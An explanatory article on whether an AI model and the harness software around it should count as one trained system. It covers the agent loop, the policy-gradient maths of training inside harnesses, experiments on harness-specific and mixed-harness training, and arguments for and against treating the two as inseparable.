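# Whether an AI model and its harness should be treated as one trained system

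## What are a model, a harness and an agent?

An AI agent is a software system that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, such as fixing a bug in a program or booking a flight. It consists of a model and a harness. The model is the trained part, a very large set of numbers called weights that together turn an input text into an output text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It assembles the model's input, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, and ends the run. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known harnesses for programming.

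For some years, companies trained and released models, and other people then wrote software around them. Some developers now train their models inside the harnesses they ship, which raises the question of whether a model and its harness are still two components or have become one trained system. The answer affects what a benchmark score measures, what a safety test covers and who has which legal duties.

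### Agent = Model + Harness

The usual starting point is a formula from early 2026, "Agent = Model + Harness." It comes from Trivedy (2026), *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a blog post for LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents. Trivedy adds, "If you're not the model, you're the harness." By this rule, the harness includes system prompts, tool descriptions, the file system, the code that starts helper agents and the checks that run after each edit. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, a study of the source code of eleven agent systems, credit Trivedy with making the formula popular. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* had already defined an "agent harness (or scaffold)" in much the same way in January 2026. Scaffold, or scaffolding, is the older term, and people use it mostly for software added to a finished model.

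*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) treats a model as a learned function that takes a context c and returns an output y, written y = LMₘ(c), where m identifies the model. The context is whatever the harness passes in on that call, which is text and sometimes images or video. The function keeps nothing between calls, and it cannot run code, look anything up or install a package. Even a chat window needs a simple harness, because some program has to store the earlier messages and send them again with each new one. Strictly, one model means one checkpoint, a saved version of the weights. Further training produces a different function, even when the product name stays the same.

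Definitions of a harness are less consistent. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) adopts Trivedy's formula but lists the choice of model among the harness's settings, so swapping models would count as changing the harness. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) records a narrower usage, in which scaffolding means the prompts, tool descriptions and memory that shape the model's behaviour, and harness means only the loop that calls the model and executes its requests. De Macedo's *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) sets four conditions: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; tools that reach an outside environment; active management of the context; and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. Read strictly, the context condition may exclude mini-SWE-agent, a research harness of about 100 lines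 that simply appends every step to one growing history, but Barbaste and colleagues, who start from de Macedo's definition, count it as a harness. An "evaluation harness" is a different kind of software, which runs a whole agent through a set of test tasks and grades the results.

### Three procedures and a loop

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study that ran the same models under several harnesses on medical tasks, give the broad usage a mathematical form. A harness h is a triple of procedures, (C, U, T). C builds the context. U carries out the requested action, collects the result and updates the state. T decides when to stop. The state s holds the history of the run, the files, any plan, the condition of the environment and the remaining budget. On a task x, as long as T(sₜ) = 0, the agent repeats:

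cₜ = C(sₜ)

aₜ ~ πₘ(· | cₜ)

(oₜ, sₜ₊₁) ~ U(· | sₜ, aₜ; x)

In the first line, the harness h turns the current state into a context. In the second, the model m samples an output aₜ from πₘ, its probability distribution over possible responses to that context. In the third, the harness executes that output, which yields an observation oₜ and a new state. An agent is the pair (m, h), and a grader scores the complete record of its run from 0 to 1.

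The model appears only in the middle line, and all its input comes through C. Two harnesses with identical tools but different versions of C therefore give the same model different inputs, and may get different behaviour back. An agent can use a file it read forty steps earlier only if C copied the file, or a summary of it, into the current context.

Even in theory, the model and the harness are not perfectly separate, because U may call a model, for instance to summarise a long history. In Wang and colleagues' study, the same model m does that work, so its weights contribute to the harness's half of the loop as well as the model's.

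### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a user asks Codex to repair a function that misreads dates. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer, describes what happens between the request and the reply. Codex's developers call this whole process one "turn", though it can contain hundreds of tool calls.

1. The harness builds the prompt (C). It puts together general instructions, definitions of the tools on offer, a description of what the sandbox permits, the current folder and, at the end, the user's request.
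2. The model generates some reasoning and a tool call: a request to print the file that contains the date function. At this point the request is only text, and nothing has happened on the computer.
3. The harness runs the command and appends the call and its output to the history (U). It then sends the longer history back as the next prompt (C).
4. The model generates an edit to the file.
5. The harness applies the edit and records the result (U).
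6. The model requests a run of the tests. The harness runs them, one fails, and the error message goes into the history. The model generates a corrected edit, and after another round the tests pass.
7. The model generates a message to the user that contains no tool call. The harness treats such a message as the end of the turn and returns control to the user (T).

So the model makes every decision about the bug, and the harness does everything that touches the computer. The stop in step 7 involves both, because the model's output triggers it only under a rule in the harness. Other rules are possible. In a pattern Trivedy describes, the "Ralph Loop", the harness intercepts the attempt to finish and submits the original request again in a fresh context, so the run continues even with the same weights and the same final message.

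Codex also shows signs of a closer fit between the model and the harness. Its general instructions differ by model, so C depends on m. When the history grows past a threshold, the harness performs compaction, replacing the history with a shorter list of items so that the run can continue. OpenAI's servers produce that list, and one item in it is encrypted data that the harness cannot read. In Bolin's words, this item preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation.

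### Post-training, rollouts and two kinds of harness

Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text, which gives it a general command of language. All later training is called post-training, and for agents an important part of it is reinforcement learning on tasks. The agent attempts many tasks, a reward function scores each attempt (by checking whether the tests pass, for example), and a program called the trainer adjusts the weights to make outputs like those in the high-scoring attempts more likely. A rollout is one complete attempt, including all the model's inputs and outputs and the rewards. A model alone cannot produce a rollout of this kind, because a harness has to build the contexts, execute the actions and stop the run. The weights therefore adjust to inputs that a particular C assembled. Hugging Face points out that a bad prompt used during training can mean training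 again, whereas one in a deployed agent takes only a quick edit to fix.

A model's native harness is the one its developer ships with it and, by the developer's account or outsiders' inference, trained it in. Claude Code is the native harness of Anthropic's Claude models, and Codex of OpenAI's GPT models.

A neutral harness is a minimal one that testers use unchanged for models from different developers. Terminal-Bench, a test of work at the command line, has one named Terminus, written partly because Claude Code and some other agents did not accept models from other companies. Terminus has a single tool, a terminal session that receives the model's output as keystrokes, and was designed with no particular model in mind, according to Terminal-Bench (2025). SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair real bugs reported on the code-hosting site GitHub, uses mini-SWE-agent in the same role for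 its "Bash Only" ranking, because the top entries on its open ranking use very different scaffolds. A neutral harness favours no developer by design, but it still has its own C, U and T, and a model whose post-training relied on a special file-editing tool will not have that tool in a bare terminal.

### The older picture

Until recently, most people in the field assumed that training changes a model's weights and that scaffolding is added afterwards without changing them. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known demonstration of this approach in *SWE-agent*. They "assume a fixed LM" and change only the interface between the model and the computer. They reasoned that the ordinary Linux command line works well for people but badly for language models. For instance, it returns too many search results and gives no warning when an edit breaks a file.

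The replacement has a file viewer that shows at most 100 lines at a time, a search command that returns at most 50 results, and an edit command that rewrites a numbered range of lines and then displays the new version. A syntax checker rejects edits that would introduce certain errors. The harness also shortens all but the last five observations to one line each to keep the context short.

With OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo as the model, SWE-agent solved 12.47% of the 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench. The previous best system, which retrieved relevant files and had a model write the fix in one go, solved 3.8%. On a 300-task subset, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% with SWE-agent's interface and 11.0% with only the plain command line. Removing just the edit command from SWE-agent lowered its score to 10.3%. With a search tool that showed results one at a time, as human code editors do, the agent scored 12.0%, worse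 than the 15.7% it scored with no search tool, because it tended to page through every match.

Yang and colleagues stress that the interface is portable. They developed it with GPT-4 Turbo, and it also worked with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which solved 10.46% of the full set. That supports the older picture, since an outside team's harness improved two companies' models without changing their weights. But the same results hint at a problem with that picture, because the models' ranking changed with the software around them. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 Turbo under the retrieval method, 3.79% to 1.31%, while GPT-4 Turbo came out ahead under SWE-agent. This happened in 2024, without any joint training.

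De Macedo (2026) keeps the old division between model and harness, defining a harness as "engineering around the model, not modification of it" and holding that a good one should get reliable work out of many models. This correctly describes a running agent, since using Claude Code does not change Claude's weights, but it does not address how those weights were trained. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), describes a newer phase in which developers train planning, tool use and error recovery into the model itself, so that the model does work the harness used to do.

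### What "one system" can mean

People who call a model and its harness one system may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

Calling a model and its harness one trained system can simply mean that the developer trained the model inside the harness, as Trivedy says of Claude Code and Codex. To check this, we need the training record or, since companies rarely publish that, the developer's own account. Test scores are a poor substitute, because a model does not always do best in the harness it was trained in. Trivedy notes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored far lower in Claude Code than in other harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

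Wang and colleagues call an agent's score "a property of a model-harness pair". In a weak sense this is true of every agent, because no model acts without a harness. Testing the stronger claim, that an agent's performance can't be divided between the two, requires running every model under every harness. The credit is easy to divide if one harness raises every model's score by about the same amount, but not if the best harness differs from model to model. Wang and colleagues found that no single harness was best across their models and tasks, and that the harness and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variation in outcomes. Nearly all their pairings joined a model from one developer to a harness from another, so this kind of dependence can occur even when the model and harness have different makers.

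The claim about risk is that a safety verdict on the model alone, or on the harness alone, is worth little. For example, a harness with strict permissions can block a deletion command that the model outputs, but someone who connects the same model, with the same weights, to a looser harness loses that protection. Guo and colleagues lean this way when they argue that safety, like success, depends on how the model, harness and task interact. Testing the claim would require running the same model through the same dangerous situations in several harnesses to see whether the safety verdict carries over. Bug-fixing scores cannot test it, because two harnesses with equal scores may block completely different commands.

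The last claim is that the law should treat the model and harness as one thing. Experiments can inform this claim but can't establish it. It depends on who controls each part, who can carry out a given duty and what existing statutes cover. A company that sells both parts as one product could reasonably be held responsible for both, even if engineers can easily separate them. A developer that publishes only its model's weights is in a different position because it doesn't control the harnesses other people write.

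## How does a harness become part of a model's training?

A harness affects a model's weights mainly through reinforcement learning, because every rollout takes place inside one. The trainer doesn't change the harness or compute a gradient for it, but the harness supplies every context the model is trained on in this training.

### The objective and its gradient

In the notation of the agent loop, a harness h has three procedures, C (context), U (execution) and T (stopping), and m now stands for the weights that training will change. On a task x, the probability that the agent (m, h) produces a particular rollout τ is a product over its steps:

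P(τ) = ∏ₜ πₘ(aₜ | C(sₜ)) · U(oₜ, sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ; x)

The first factor is the probability that the model gives output aₜ in the context C(sₜ). The second is the probability that executing this output produces the observation oₜ and the new state sₜ₊₁. T sets the number of steps. The developer wants weights that earn a high reward R on average, over the training tasks and over the rollouts that the agent produces on them:

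J(m, h) = E[R(τ)]

Training moves the weights in the direction that raises J, which is the gradient ∇J with respect to m. Since ∇P = P · ∇log P, this gradient is itself an average, E[R(τ) · ∇log P(τ)], and a trainer can estimate it by running the agent many times. The logarithm splits the product into two sums:

log P(τ) = Σₜ log πₘ(aₜ | C(sₜ)) + Σₜ log U(oₜ, sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ; x)

The second sum does not depend on m, so its gradient is zero and only the first remains:

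∇J(m, h) = E[ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇log πₘ(aₜ | C(sₜ)) ]

This is the standard policy gradient with the harness made explicit. It makes each output of a high-scoring run more likely in the context where the model produced it.

The harness is ordinary code with no adjustable weights, so it has no gradient, but it determines what the formula adds up. C(sₜ) is the condition in every term, U and T determine which states a run passes through, and R scores whatever U left behind. A context that C never builds contributes nothing to the sum. The model may still handle such a context, since training on some inputs often carries over to others, but the gradient does not directly train it to. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) write in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* that the agent trains on "states constructed by that harness".

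Trainers rarely use the raw reward. Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the agent attempts the same task several times, often eight. The trainer replaces R(τ) with an advantage, which is the run's reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the outputs of above-average runs more likely and those of below-average runs less likely.

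Training a model through a harness does not require access to the harness's internals. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *ClawGym II* (Song, Bai and colleagues, 2026) both train models through finished products such as Claude Code by placing a proxy between the harness and the model. The harness sends requests to the proxy as it would to its usual provider. The proxy passes them to the model in training and records the exact input and output tokens (word fragments), with their probabilities. A mask then restricts the update to tokens the model generated. The system prompt, tool results and error messages stay in the context, but the model is not trained to predict them.

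Compaction complicates this because the next call starts from the summary. One rollout therefore becomes several sequences, and the model trains on the later ones from the summary onwards. The derivation also assumed that U does not depend on m, which is false when the harness has the model write the summary. Song and colleagues leave these summaries and the work of helper agents out of the update, because a single reward at the end of the run is a poor measure of what each contributed. The summaries still affect the later contexts.

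### One edit tool, two formats

Suppose a harness has an edit tool that accepts only search-and-replace calls, in which the model gives the file, the old text and the new text. After its earlier training, the model writes a quarter of its edits this way and three-quarters as patches, which are blocks of lines marked for removal or addition. Assume that its fixes are correct 80% of the time in either format and that a rejected edit ends in failure.

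Write p for the probability of the search-and-replace format, and let one adjustable number z control it, so that p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If q₁ and q₂ are the success rates with search-and-replace and with patches, the expected reward is J = p·q₁ + (1 − p)·q₂, and its slope is

dJ/dz = p(1 − p)(q₁ − q₂)

In this harness q₁ = 0.8 and q₂ = 0, so the slope is 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.15 and the trainer raises z. In a harness that accepts only patches, the two success rates swap, so the slope is −0.15 and the trainer lowers z. The model, the bugs and the quality of the fixes are the same in both cases, so the harness alone determines the direction of the update.

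GRPO does the same thing more crudely. Suppose that of eight sampled runs, two use search-and-replace and pass, while six use patches and fail, most of them after a correct diagnosis. The average reward is 0.25, so before any scaling, each passing run has an advantage of +0.75 and each failing run −0.25. The trainer applies a run's advantage to every token the model generated in that run. This makes the correct diagnoses in the failed runs a little less likely too, because a run gets the same reward whether its diagnosis or its format was wrong.

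Real harnesses are more forgiving because they describe the format in the prompt and return an error message, so the model can try again. That puts q₂ above zero and weakens the pull, but its direction stays the same as long as q₁ is larger than q₂. If the model never produces the accepted format, even on a retry, all eight runs fail, every advantage is zero and the weights do not change.

### What developers have said

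There is little direct evidence that companies train models this way. The clearest statement about a commercial product comes from Gabriel Chua, a developer experience engineer at OpenAI, who wrote in February 2026 that "Codex models are trained in the presence of the harness." He says the models learn tool use, execution loops, compaction and iterative verification during training. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), in *How I think about Codex*, quoted the passage and said it was the first time he had seen an OpenAI insider acknowledge this.

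Chua has first-hand knowledge of the company but doesn't say what share of training time uses the harness, which version is used, or whether Codex models also train in other harnesses. Chua adds that OpenAI also shapes the harness around how the model plans, calls tools and recovers from failure. Engineers make these changes by watching the model and editing the harness code, without gradient updates.

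Other evidence is weaker. Trivedy's claim about Claude Code is an outsider's account of Anthropic's training. The signs of a close fit between model and harness in Codex, such as its encrypted compaction item, could also come from engineers adapting the harness to a finished model. In *Codex as a platform*, OpenAI's Bonamy and Choi (2026) attribute a large benchmark gain to retained reasoning and compaction, but they are describing how the harness runs a model, not how OpenAI trained it.

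Academic and open-source teams disclose far more. They show what training inside a harness does to a model, though mostly with models much smaller than commercial ones.

### Three harnesses, separate training under each

Kim and colleagues ran the most controlled of these experiments. They used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as "Put two pencils in the drawer", and turned its commands into 13 tools. The agent trains on 3,553 tasks and faces 274 others in the test. Kim and colleagues then wrote three harnesses that differ only in how much help they give:

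- The low-information harness describes each tool in one line ("Move to a receptacle") and returns the plain observation after each step.
- The middle harness adds, at every step, a list of the tools that would work in the current state.
- The high-information harness also states what the agent is carrying, and it describes each tool's preconditions and its role in completing a task.

Two of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, were trained separately under each harness. Training used GRPO and GiGPO, a variant that also gives credit to individual steps. The results are averages over three random seeds.

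Before any of this training, models scored higher with harnesses that gave them more help, and the strongest model gained the most. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, which received none of this training, solved 17.1% of the hardest chores with the low-information harness and 61.0% with the high-information one. The small Qwen models solved none of those chores with most harnesses, so they could not use the help they were given.

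The richer harnesses kept most of their advantage after training. With GRPO, the 3-billion-parameter model in the high-information harness beat the 7-billion-parameter model in the low-information one by 14.1 points.

The most important result here is that adding a richer harness after training worked less well than training with it from the start. Kim and colleagues trained models under a low-information harness and tested them with richer ones. For the 7-billion model with GRPO, training with the richer harness from the start did better by 20.7 points for the middle harness and 22.5 for the high-information one. A second round of training, with a fifth of the original budget, closed part of the gap. It raised the 3-billion model with GiGPO from 67.6% to 75.9% in the high-information harness, still 6.2 points behind a model trained there throughout. For the middle harness, the second round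 added only 2.2 points and left a gap of 11.7.

A harness's value depended on whether the model had trained with it. But the list of usable tools comes straight from the simulator, which can determine every valid move. An ordinary harness for office work or programming has no such source. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and note that most earlier work on ALFWorld gave agents even more information without pointing it out.

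### When the tools or the tasks change

Kim and colleagues also changed the tools after training. In a mild change, they renamed the tools, so that "Go" became "NavigateTo". In a stronger one, they merged the 13 tools into 5, so that moving, opening and closing all went through one tool with an "action" setting. The tools did the same things as before, and the system prompt described the new versions.

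The low-information models still performed well after the renaming, but their scores fell sharply after the merger. With GRPO, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 2.7%, compared with 13.5% for the same model without this training, so training had made it worse at using an unfamiliar interface. With GiGPO, scores fell by 47.8 points for the model from the low-information harness, 45.2 for the middle one and 17.3 (from 86.9% to 69.6%) for the high-information one.

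The failed calls follow the same pattern as the edit-tool example. The new format required a call to "ReceptacleControl" with the action "navigate_to", but the low-information model wrote `GoTo("countertop 1")`, naming a tool that did not exist in either version. In the middle harness, the model wrote `goto_dresser()`. Malformed calls made up 81.2% of the low-information model's attempts and 75.1% of the middle model's. The high-information model used the right format in 95.7% of its attempts, though about a third of those calls were for actions that were impossible in the current state.

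A list of usable tools was therefore not enough to keep the middle model flexible. The high-information model had trained with long descriptions that explained what each tool was for, and it followed new descriptions much better. The long training descriptions are a likely explanation, but Kim and colleagues did not isolate their effect, and the high-information harness differs from the middle one in two ways.

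Scores were also higher in the high-information harness when the tasks changed. After training with GiGPO on only the hardest type of chore, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 28.8% across all types in the low-information harness and 73.4% in the high-information one. With GRPO, the scores were 33.1% and 50.6%. On tasks that involved cooling an object, which the model had never trained on, the GiGPO score was 0% in the low-information harness and 51.4% in the high-information one.

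These experiments cover small models and mostly one simulated environment. A repeat on WebShop, a simulated online store, showed the same pattern when the tools changed, and the plain-harness model fell from 54.7% to 33.5% under GiGPO. Kim and colleagues restrict their conclusions to compact models trained for a fixed workflow. A frontier model has been trained on far more kinds of interface, and its behavior may be much harder to narrow.

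### Improving the harness and the model together

In all of these runs the harness stayed fixed while the weights changed. The Darwin Agent Team built *HarnessX* (2026) to change both. Its loop works as follows:

1. The current model runs a set of tasks in the current harness, and a fixed checker scores each run.
2. The complete records go into a shared replay buffer, a store that keeps only the most recent rounds, each labelled with the harness version that produced it.
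3. A second, stronger model (Claude Opus 4.6) reads the records, looks for recurring failures and proposes edits to the harness's code, prompts or tools. An automatic check rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent had already solved.
4. The trainer updates the weights with GRPO on the same records.
5. The new model and the new harness start the next round.

A harness has no gradient, so in step 3 a program tries an edit to it, runs the agent again and compares scores. Step 4 compares runs of the same task across recent harness versions, so when a strategy works under any of them, training can raise the probability of the outputs that produced it. To keep the update mathematically valid, the trainer evaluates each old run in the contexts built by that run's harness and computes the gradient only over the model's output tokens. Reusing the records also saves money, because training the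 model requires no extra runs.

The Darwin Agent Team tested the loop with the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on WebShop and on GAIA, a set of research questions that require web searches and files. Editing the harness while the model's weights stayed frozen raised the best GAIA score from 20.3% to 37.4% and the best WebShop score from 36.0% to 49.0%. Training the model as well raised the best scores to 41.7% and 54.0%. In the final round, doing both scored 3.4 points higher on GAIA and 4.0 points higher on WebShop than editing the harness alone.

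Most of the improvement therefore came from the harness edits. The joint loop solved only about four or five more tasks on each benchmark, out of 103 on GAIA and 100 on WebShop. All the scores come from the tasks on which the system improved itself, so they don't show how it would do on new ones. The Darwin Agent Team predicts that training the model in a fixed harness would also hit a ceiling, but the experiment has no run that trains the model alone. It therefore cannot show that joint improvement beats both model training alone and harness editing alone.

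In HarnessX, the Darwin Agent Team raised a frozen 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on ALFWorld from 53.0% to 97.0% by editing only the harness. Kim and colleagues found that a better harness helped much less when it was introduced after training, but their models had just trained in a poor harness and adapted to it. The Darwin Agent Team had not trained the Qwen model in this way. HarnessX also tailored its edits to the model's observed failures and then scored them on the same tasks. A late change of harness can evidently help a lot, but it may help least when a model has specialised in a different harness.

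### Training across several harnesses

If training in one harness ties a model to it, training in several should loosen the tie. The objective becomes a weighted average over harnesses, and so does its gradient:

∇J_mix(m) = Σₕ wₕ · ∇J(m, h)

In the edit-tool example, training in a harness that uses search-and-replace pushes z by +0.15, and training in one that uses patches pushes it by −0.15. With equal weights, the two cancel. But C builds a different prompt in each harness, and the prompt describes the format. Reading the description and following it earns a reward in both harnesses, so mixed training should favour that behaviour over a fixed habit of using either format.

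Three recent papers report numbers, and *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites all three as examples of reinforcement learning in native and mixed harnesses.

Xu and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 in one harness at a time, using the same algorithm. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of bug-fixing tasks, rose by 22.6 points in Codex, 6.2 in Pi, 4.8 in Claude Code and 0.6 in Qwen Code. The gain in Qwen Code may have been small because the model already fitted that harness, which comes from the same developer. The gains alone can't confirm this, since a model that starts with a low score in one harness has more room to improve there.

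Song and colleagues trained a larger Qwen3 model of about 30 billion parameters through OpenClaw, a personal-assistant harness, and separately through Claude Code. On their own test of office and computer tasks, the model's score rose from 52.64 to 62.62 in OpenClaw and from 37.06 to 51.87 in Claude Code. The two gains are not directly comparable because the OpenClaw run started from a model that had already received some preparatory training. In each harness, the trained model beat a Qwen3 model with about eight times as many parameters but without this training.

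They then trained one model in both harnesses at once, with each task appearing in both and the batches randomly mixed. In each harness, the resulting model matched or slightly beat the specialist trained for it, even though the batches were no larger and each harness therefore got only about half the runs. The model was tested only in the two harnesses used for training, so it is unclear whether it would cope with a third.

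Song and colleagues also differ from HarnessX in comparing each run's reward only with rewards from other runs of the same task in the same harness. When runs from several harnesses share one average, runs in the easiest harness tend to score above it, so training reinforces whatever the model did there, good or bad. In theory this effect cancels out over many runs, but with only a handful per task it adds noise. HarnessX averages across harnesses despite the noise so that the model can learn from the contrasts between harness versions.

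Wei, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative test in *HarnessBandit*. They trained versions of a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 2,000 tasks in up to six harnesses, including Codex, OpenClaw and Gemini CLI, and gave each version 150 updates. They then tested the model on two benchmarks with new tasks. PinchBench runs in OpenClaw, and ClawEval runs in a harness that none of the versions had trained in.

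| Training | PinchBench, mean score (OpenClaw) | ClawEval, mean score (unseen harness) | ClawEval, solved at least once in three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.330 | 0.534 | 36.0% |
| OpenClaw and Codex, mixed | 0.493 | 0.490 | 29.8% |
| Six harnesses, mixed at random | 0.331 | 0.510 | 38.5% |
| Six harnesses, scheduled by HarnessBandit | 0.506 | 0.556 | 41.6% |

After training in two harnesses, the model improved greatly in one of them but did worse in the unseen harness than it had before training. This is consistent with the model being tied to the training harness. The new tasks in ClawEval could explain some of the loss, but the model in the last row trained on the same tasks and improved.

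Training on the random mix of six harnesses did not change the PinchBench score. Wei and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to interference, in which an update that helps in one harness hurts in another. Their scheduler picks one harness for each update, using two running measurements. The first is the average size of the advantages, which is near zero when all runs of a task get the same reward and there is nothing to learn. The second is the angle between the harness's gradient and the recent gradients of the other five, estimated from a sample of 65,536 coordinates. The scheduler favours harnesses that score well on both measurements but still uses the others.

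The scheduled version had the best mean score on both tests. But its lead over the untrained model in the unseen harness is small, and both score 26.7% on the stricter count of tasks solved in all three tries. The PinchBench scores also come from a single run per task. For this very small model, careful mixing mainly prevented the damage that narrower training did elsewhere, and improved scores a little.

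*Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) reports a clearer benefit. It treats a harness as a combination of separate design choices and trains on a small set of combinations that covers the choices evenly. Across several benchmarks and model sizes, the resulting models did better than models trained through a single complex harness, both in combinations not used in training and in outside harnesses. Like HarnessBandit, it suggests that how the harnesses are varied matters as well as how much.

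Zhang and colleagues found that the best harness changes from model to model. They ran no training, but they propose making the use of unfamiliar harnesses an explicit training goal. They would give the model the same tasks in many harnesses and reward it both for solving the task and for finishing the run properly. They would then test it on new tasks in harnesses it had not trained in, giving each version they compare the same training budget.

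## Does the line between scaffolding and training still make sense?

Training a model in several harnesses can loosen its tie to any one of them. Some companies, however, ship a model and a harness together and keep adjusting both, and several writers now hold that such a pair has become one thing. Their argument has four steps:

1. Training fitted the model's weights to the contexts that one harness built.
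2. Engineers revised that harness to suit those weights.
3. If each of two things took its shape from the other, nobody can describe or judge one without the other.
4. So the model and its harness are one system, and the line between scaffolding and training has collapsed.

Steps 1 and 2 are historical claims that company records could settle. Step 3 is a general principle that the conclusion depends on, but most statements of the argument leave it out.

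### The case for a collapse

Nicolas Bustamante makes the boldest case in his essay "Model-Harness Fit" (2026). According to Vaughan's *The Harness Hypothesis*, Bustamante argues that models are not portable between harnesses because post-training builds in a particular set of tools, argument formats, habits of saving notes and rules for citing them. Vaughan sums this up as "The wire format is part of the model," where the wire format is the exact text in which a model writes a tool call.

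Codex and Claude Code differ in many such details. Codex edits files with patches, while Claude Code uses string replacement. Codex has eight commands for directing helper agents, and Claude Code has a single tool. Models trained for Codex also output a special tag when they cite a stored memory. The Codex harness uses the tag to count how often each memory is used, and lets memories decay based on that count. Claude Code does not read the tag. Vaughan writes that if a Codex-trained model ran there, the tag would appear in the text shown to the user, the count would never rise, and the memory would get worse without any error message. He gives no measurement of how often this happens.

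*Harnesses Aren't Portable*, a blog post by dangquan1402 (2026), adds the example of TodoWrite, a Claude Code tool that only writes a plan into the conversation. According to the post, the tool is useful only because Anthropic trained Claude models to keep track of long tasks with it, and it doesn't help another company's model. If that is right, the tool's usefulness depends on both the harness and the model's weights.

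The most detailed evidence for step 1 comes from *Better Models* (Ronacher, 2026), which investigates failed edits in Pi, an open-source harness. Pi's edit tool takes a list of replacements, each with an old text and a new text. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added an invented field, such as "requireUnique" or "matchCase", and Pi rejected the call. Older Claude models did not do this. A single edit request in a new session never triggered this failure, but when Ronacher continued one user's long session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. In the failed calls he inspected, the old and new texts were correct to the byte.

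Ronacher hypothesizes that Anthropic trained its newer models in Claude Code or something very like it. Claude Code's edit tool takes a file path, an old text, a new text and one optional field. A model used to that pattern may try to add one more field, and since Pi's format has no such field, the model makes up a different name each time. Claude Code also repairs bad calls, mostly silently, by dropping unknown fields and accepting alternative names. In the edit-tool example from the last section, these repairs make good and bad calls succeed equally often (q₁ = q₂), so the slope p(1 − p)(q₁ − q₂) is zero and training does nothing to remove the habit.

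This is a guess, since the company has not described its training in such detail. The OpenAI Codex models that Ronacher tried did not show the problem, so training with one harness doesn't always cause it.

The evidence for step 2 is mostly what companies have said about themselves. Gabriel Chua of OpenAI, in a passage Willison quoted, describes the model and harness influencing each other. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, says something similar about its SWE-1.5 model in a statement quoted in Arize's *The end of fine-tuning*. Cognition trained an open model by reinforcement learning in its own harness, then used the result in its own work, which exposed faults in the harness. It says it aims to "co-optimize models and harness".

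*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) goes further by giving a small, 8-billion-parameter model one set of actions for both editing the harness and solving the task. Unlike HarnessX, it does not need a second, stronger model to propose the harness edits. Steps 1 and 2 then happen in a single training process.

### Objections

Two things don't become one just because they share a history. A locksmith cuts a key to fit one lock, but we can still measure the key without the lock, or lose one and keep the other. We need the lock only to find out whether the key works.

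Step 3 therefore combines two claims. One of them, that nobody can *describe* a model without its harness, is false. A checkpoint can be identified by its weights alone, and a harness is a program with its own versions, which anyone can read in the case of Codex. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) proposes describing every harness using the same eight components, as a "versioned part of the system in its own right". The paper also holds that the model alone no longer identifies the system under evaluation once agents can modify their own harnesses. These positions are compatible because a full description of the system can name the model and the harness separately.

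Nobody can judge a model without a harness. This was equally true of GPT-4 Turbo in SWE-agent, and nobody had trained those two together, so it can't be a consequence of joint training.

A harness can also help models it wasn't developed for. *HarnessNet* (2026) developed a harness for ALFWorld, the simulated household, with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, and then tested it with other models. With the harness, Google's Gemma 4 solved 68.81% of the test tasks, and Ornith 1.5, a fine-tuned version of the same Qwen model, solved 49.54%. Without it, all three models failed most of the tasks. The harness thus helped a model from another family more than it helped a close relative of the original, though general ability may account for some of that gap. Barbaste and colleagues describe a similar result for bug-fixing, where a harness that a program had improved step by step, starting from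 little more than a command line, also worked with models from other families.

*Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes a model for office work that was trained in three harnesses to reduce its dependence on any one of them.

Defenders of the collapse argument can accept all of this, because they need only claim that a swap loses something, and sometimes it does. *EvoX* (2026) found that Claude Code was the best harness for Claude Opus 5 and Codex the best for GPT-6 Astra. But on a benchmark by the security company Endor Labs, cited by Vaughan, GPT-5.5 scored 61.5% for working code in Codex and 87.2% in Cursor, a harness from another company. The testers could measure these differences only by separating the model from the harness.

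A mismatch that comes from training may also be fixable without training. When Ronacher turned on strict tool use, in which the server stops the model from generating any token that would break the tool's declared format, the invented fields disappeared in his runs. But Anthropic runs the server and limits how complex a format strict mode accepts, so an outside harness can use this fix only under conditions Anthropic sets.

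onusoz (2026), in *Measuring Model Harness Sensitivity*, accepts that post-training suits a model to a certain harness but notes that inseparability is a very convenient doctrine for companies with proprietary models. A convenient doctrine can still be true. It does mean that outsiders should want to see the swap tried.

The message format is a close precedent for the harness. Developers train every chat model on conversations in a fixed layout, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows how the system prompts in that training data list the available tools. The layout differs between model families. The blog The Typical Set writes out the same search request for three models: OpenAI's gpt-oss declares the arguments to be JSON, a standard notation for structured data; DeepSeek's model puts its own markers around the call; and GLM-5 tags each argument separately. If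 the software that serves a model doesn't support its layout, the output comes back garbled. Chat models depend on a message format at least as heavily as any model depends on its native harness, yet people documented the format and wrote software to read it without concluding that the format was the model.

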